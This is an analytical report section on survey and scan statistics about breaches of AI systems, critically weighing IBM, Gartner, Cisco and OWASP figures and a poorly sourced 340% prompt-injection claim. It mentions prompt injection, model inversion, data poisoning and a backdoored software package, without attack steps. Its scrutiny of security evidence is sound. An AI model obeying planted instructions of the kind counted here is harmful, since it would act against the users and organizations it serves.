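### Breaches of AI systems and breaches that used AI

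The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studies data breaches at several hundred organizations each year. IBM sponsors the study and analyses the results. IBM (2025) reported in July that 13% of organizations had suffered a breach of AI models or applications. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* gives the sample as 600 organizations, so 13% is about 78. Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline* reports that another 8% weren't sure whether they had suffered such a breach.

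A year later, IBM (2026) reported a share of more than 20% among 602 organizations, based on breaches between March 2025 and February 2026.

Every organization in the 2026 sample had suffered a data breach of some kind, so the 20% is a share of breached organizations, not of all companies. If one company in ten had a breach that year, 20% of those breached would be 2% of all companies.

The rise from 13% to 20% is larger than chance would normally produce in random samples of this size. But if all the organizations that were unsure in 2025 had been breached, that year's share would have been 21%, so better detection alone could explain the increase. Wider use of AI could also explain it. The study can't show whether the total number of breaches is rising, because Ponemon recruits about 600 breached organizations each year, however many there are.

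The headline figure in IBM's 2026 study is that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", meaning that the attacker used AI as a tool, mostly for deepfake impersonation or malware. IBM calls this a 56% increase, which implies about 16% the year before. The figure can't be added to a count of attacks on AI systems, because some breaches may fall under both. Victims also sometimes have to guess whether an attacker used AI. An employee may realize that a caller's voice was fake, but victims usually can't tell from malware whether a model helped to write it.

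### What the breached organizations blamed

The most common causes of the AI breaches were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). These causes fit the confirmed cases described earlier, most of which began with a stolen credential, an open server or a poisoned package. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) also reports that open-source and vendor-supplied systems had similar incident rates.

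IBM also reports that 92% of the organizations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI, compared with 97% in 2025. The 92% partly reflects how uncommon controls were in the whole sample, where only 40% of organizations used them on AI models and data. If 20% of the sample had an AI breach and 8% of those organizations had controls, then 1.6% of the sample had both, which is 4% of the organizations with controls. By the same arithmetic, 31% of the organizations without controls had an AI breach.

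The real difference is probably smaller than this, because people whose AI system has just been breached are unlikely to call its controls "proper", even if they would have done so a month earlier.

The most expensive AI breaches involved model inversion (working out a model's training data from its answers), which cost victims an average of $6.07 million, and prompt injection, which cost an average of $5.89 million. There were perhaps 120 AI breaches in total, so either group could be small enough for one very costly breach to raise its average. By comparison, the thief who emptied Grok's wallet seems to have kept about $30,000. Either some very serious prompt injection cases have stayed private or respondents use the term loosely.

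These costs are also a poor measure of what attackers earn. Across all the breaches in the study, 63% of the cost came from lost business and detecting and escalating the incident, none of which goes to attackers.

### Breaches, attacks and incidents

Other surveys count events that fall well short of a breach. The research and consulting firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025 about the previous 12 months. Cisco (2025), which sells network and security products, surveyed 8,000 business leaders with cybersecurity responsibilities in 30 markets in January and February 2025.

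| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM, 2025 | 600 organizations | A breach of AI models or applications | 13% |
| IBM, 2026 | 602 breached organizations | A breach of AI models or applications | Over 20% |
| Gartner, 2025 | 302 cybersecurity leaders | An attack on the infrastructure of generative AI applications | 29% |
| Gartner, 2025 | The same | An attack through an AI application's prompt | 32% |
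| Cisco, 2025 | 8,000 business leaders | "AI-related security incidents" | 86% |

The share of companies reporting attacks rises as the survey wording gets looser. Gartner's 32% can include a company where a customer tried to make its chatbot say something offensive, even if the attempt failed. Almost any company with a public chatbot will have had such a customer, so the other 68% may have had no chatbot or not have read its logs.

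Cisco's breakdown of incident types mixes attacks on AI systems with attacks that use AI: model theft or unauthorized access (43%), AI-enhanced social engineering (42%), attempted data poisoning (38%) and prompt injection (35%). The first type would include someone logging in to a company's chatbot account without permission, even if the company only rents the model and has no weights to steal. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports an even higher result from Unit 42, in which nearly all respondents had experienced an attack on their AI systems in the past year. Common routes included stolen credentials and abuse of model endpoints, the addresses where programs send requests to a model.

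Respondents' other answers in Cisco's survey cast doubt on how well they could identify incidents. Only 45% felt that their organization had the resources and expertise for a comprehensive AI security assessment, and 60% didn't know what employees were asking generative AI tools. Since 86% reported an incident, at least 41% of respondents must have reported one without claiming to have those resources and expertise. Some may have learned of an incident from a supplier or an obvious loss, but a manager who has only read about data poisoning could assume it had happened to them.

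### Why the web scans found so little

A third of security leaders report prompt attacks, although planted instructions appear on only about eight web pages per million. Much of the gap comes from counting companies instead of pages. If a company has 1,000 employees whose AI assistants each open 50 random web pages a day, 250 days a year, they open 12.5 million pages, about 100 of which would contain planted instructions. Most of those instructions would be pranks or attempts to keep crawlers away, but the company could truthfully report that its assistants had encountered prompt injection.

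The scans also can't detect most of what IBM counted, because a compromised API, a misconfigured cloud account or a customer typing into a chatbot leaves nothing on a public web page.

The surveys and the scans can therefore both be right, but they can't be combined to estimate how often attackers succeed, because the scans seldom show successful attacks and most of the surveys also count unsuccessful ones. IBM's study comes closest to measuring success, since a breach is an attack that worked. The 78 AI breaches in the 2025 study are compatible with IBM's statement three months earlier that large-scale attacks on AI had not materialized, because 78 companies can each lose control of an API without a mass campaign.

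### What companies notice and defend

Interviews give a better idea of the reasons behind a survey answer. Kumar, Nyström and their Microsoft colleagues interviewed 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020). At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person.

Only five of the 28 organizations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. The introduction puts the number that lacked the right tools to secure their models at 25 of 28, but the detailed results give 22 of 25, because three government bodies didn't answer satisfactorily. Security staff mostly had no way to detect or respond to an attack on a model. Some assumed that the big companies behind popular machine-learning software had already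 made it safe.

This probably makes the average company of the time look better than it was. Twenty-two of the 28 organizations worked in security-sensitive fields, including ten in cybersecurity, and the researchers picked organizations with relatively mature machine-learning projects.

Ten organizations said data poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, and six said model theft. The researchers suspected that poisoning came first partly because people remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to post abuse. Nobody chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain or on software dependencies. (The votes add up to 29, although each organization was supposed to have one.) Six years later, APIs, applications and plug-ins are among the leading causes in IBM's study, and the backdooring of the LiteLLM package was the kind of attack that got no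 votes. The respondents were worrying about the attacks that researchers wrote papers about, but they weren't necessarily wrong, because they were asked about damage rather than likelihood.

One security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that attacks on models looked "futuristic" compared with targeted phishing and ordinary malware. That was a fairly good guide to what criminals would do over the next few years.

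Companies have more defences now, though the studies used different questions, so their results can't be combined to show a trend. In 2020, three of the 25 organizations that answered said they secured their machine-learning systems. In IBM's 2026 sample, 40% used access controls on AI models and data, and fewer than half were actively securing the accounts that programs and AI agents use. More than half planned to invest in AI security and governance tools after their breach, which IBM calls an 88% increase on the year before.

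Organizations may now be more likely to raise security spending because they fear future attacks than because they have been breached. In IBM's main study, 64% of organizations planned to spend more on security after a breach. In a follow-up in May 2026, 85% planned to spend more after learning what the most advanced AI models could do in a cyberattack. However, only 456 of the 602 organizations answered the follow-up, and those most worried about AI may have been the most willing to reply.

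### The 340% increase in prompt injection

Several websites report that prompt injection attacks rose by 340% in a year, but they attribute the figure to different sources.

Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, attributes the figure to an April 2026 report by the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit that advises state and local governments. The figure doesn't appear in the center's press release, *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), or in the web page summary of the report itself, *Prompt Injections* (2026). Both also lack a second statistic that Kelly attributes to the report, that two-thirds of successful attacks went unnoticed for more than 72 hours.

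AI Magicx's *Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) attributes the 340% figure to a "2026 LLM Security Report" by OWASP, and says OWASP updated its list of the top ten risks for language-model applications in early 2026. But OWASP published the third version of that list on 4 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. AstraBastion's *State of AI Security 2026* (2026) attributes the same figure to AstraBastion's own analysis of more than 10,000 AI security incidents. Other sources present it as the output of a vendor's detection software, or as a rise in financial losses instead of attacks.

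None of these web pages gives the number of attacks in both years or defines an attack clearly enough for anyone to repeat the count. The sites may all have drawn on one real dataset and garbled its origin, or they may have copied each other. The figure cannot be used as evidence until someone produces the counts.

The closest thing to a measured growth rate is Google's finding that malicious injections on the public web rose 32% over three months. At that rate, they would rise about 204% in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.04). Both figures are uncertain without Google's underlying counts.

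Expert Insights' *HackerOne: 540% Rise In Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities In One Year* cites vulnerabilities reported through HackerOne, which runs programmes in which companies reward researchers for reporting flaws. It presents the 540% rise as a sign that attacks on AI systems are surging, but the figure doesn't measure attacks. Adoption of AI programmes on the platform also grew by 270%, so more people were looking for flaws in more places. If that growth means 3.7 times as many programmes, prompt injection reports per programme rose by about 73%, since 6.4 / 3.7 is 1.73.

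### What official bodies base their warnings on

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has judged that there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* presents this as a response to a growing threat. However, David C's argument for the judgement is based on how language models process text and does not depend on whether criminals have ever tried prompt injection. The argument is good evidence that the weakness will last, but it includes no estimate of how many attackers will use it.

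The Center for Internet Security, which has a semi-official role through its work for local governments, says in its summary that prompt injection is "likely an increasing threat" to US state and local governments. It bases this on those governments' wide use of generative AI, the technology's vulnerability to such attacks, and attackers' intent. Citing public reporting, it says attackers are "already testing" prompt injection to steal information and get into systems. Its press release two weeks later makes the evidence for theft seem firmer than the summary does, referring to real-world examples in which attackers used prompt injection to steal credentials and internal documents.

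OWASP, which is not a government body, has ranked prompt injection first in all three versions of its list, but it acknowledges that the ranking doesn't reflect the number of attacks. SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* notes the relatively low number of recorded incidents. The ranking draws on practitioners' judgement of the danger. That is a reasonable way to set priorities for a weakness that could do great harm and is hard to detect, but it doesn't show that prompt injection is the most common attack.

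Governments have firmer evidence when they can name a particular flaw, as CISA does in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. The catalogue only lists flaws that have CVE numbers, so it can't include the general weakness behind prompt injection, which doesn't have one.
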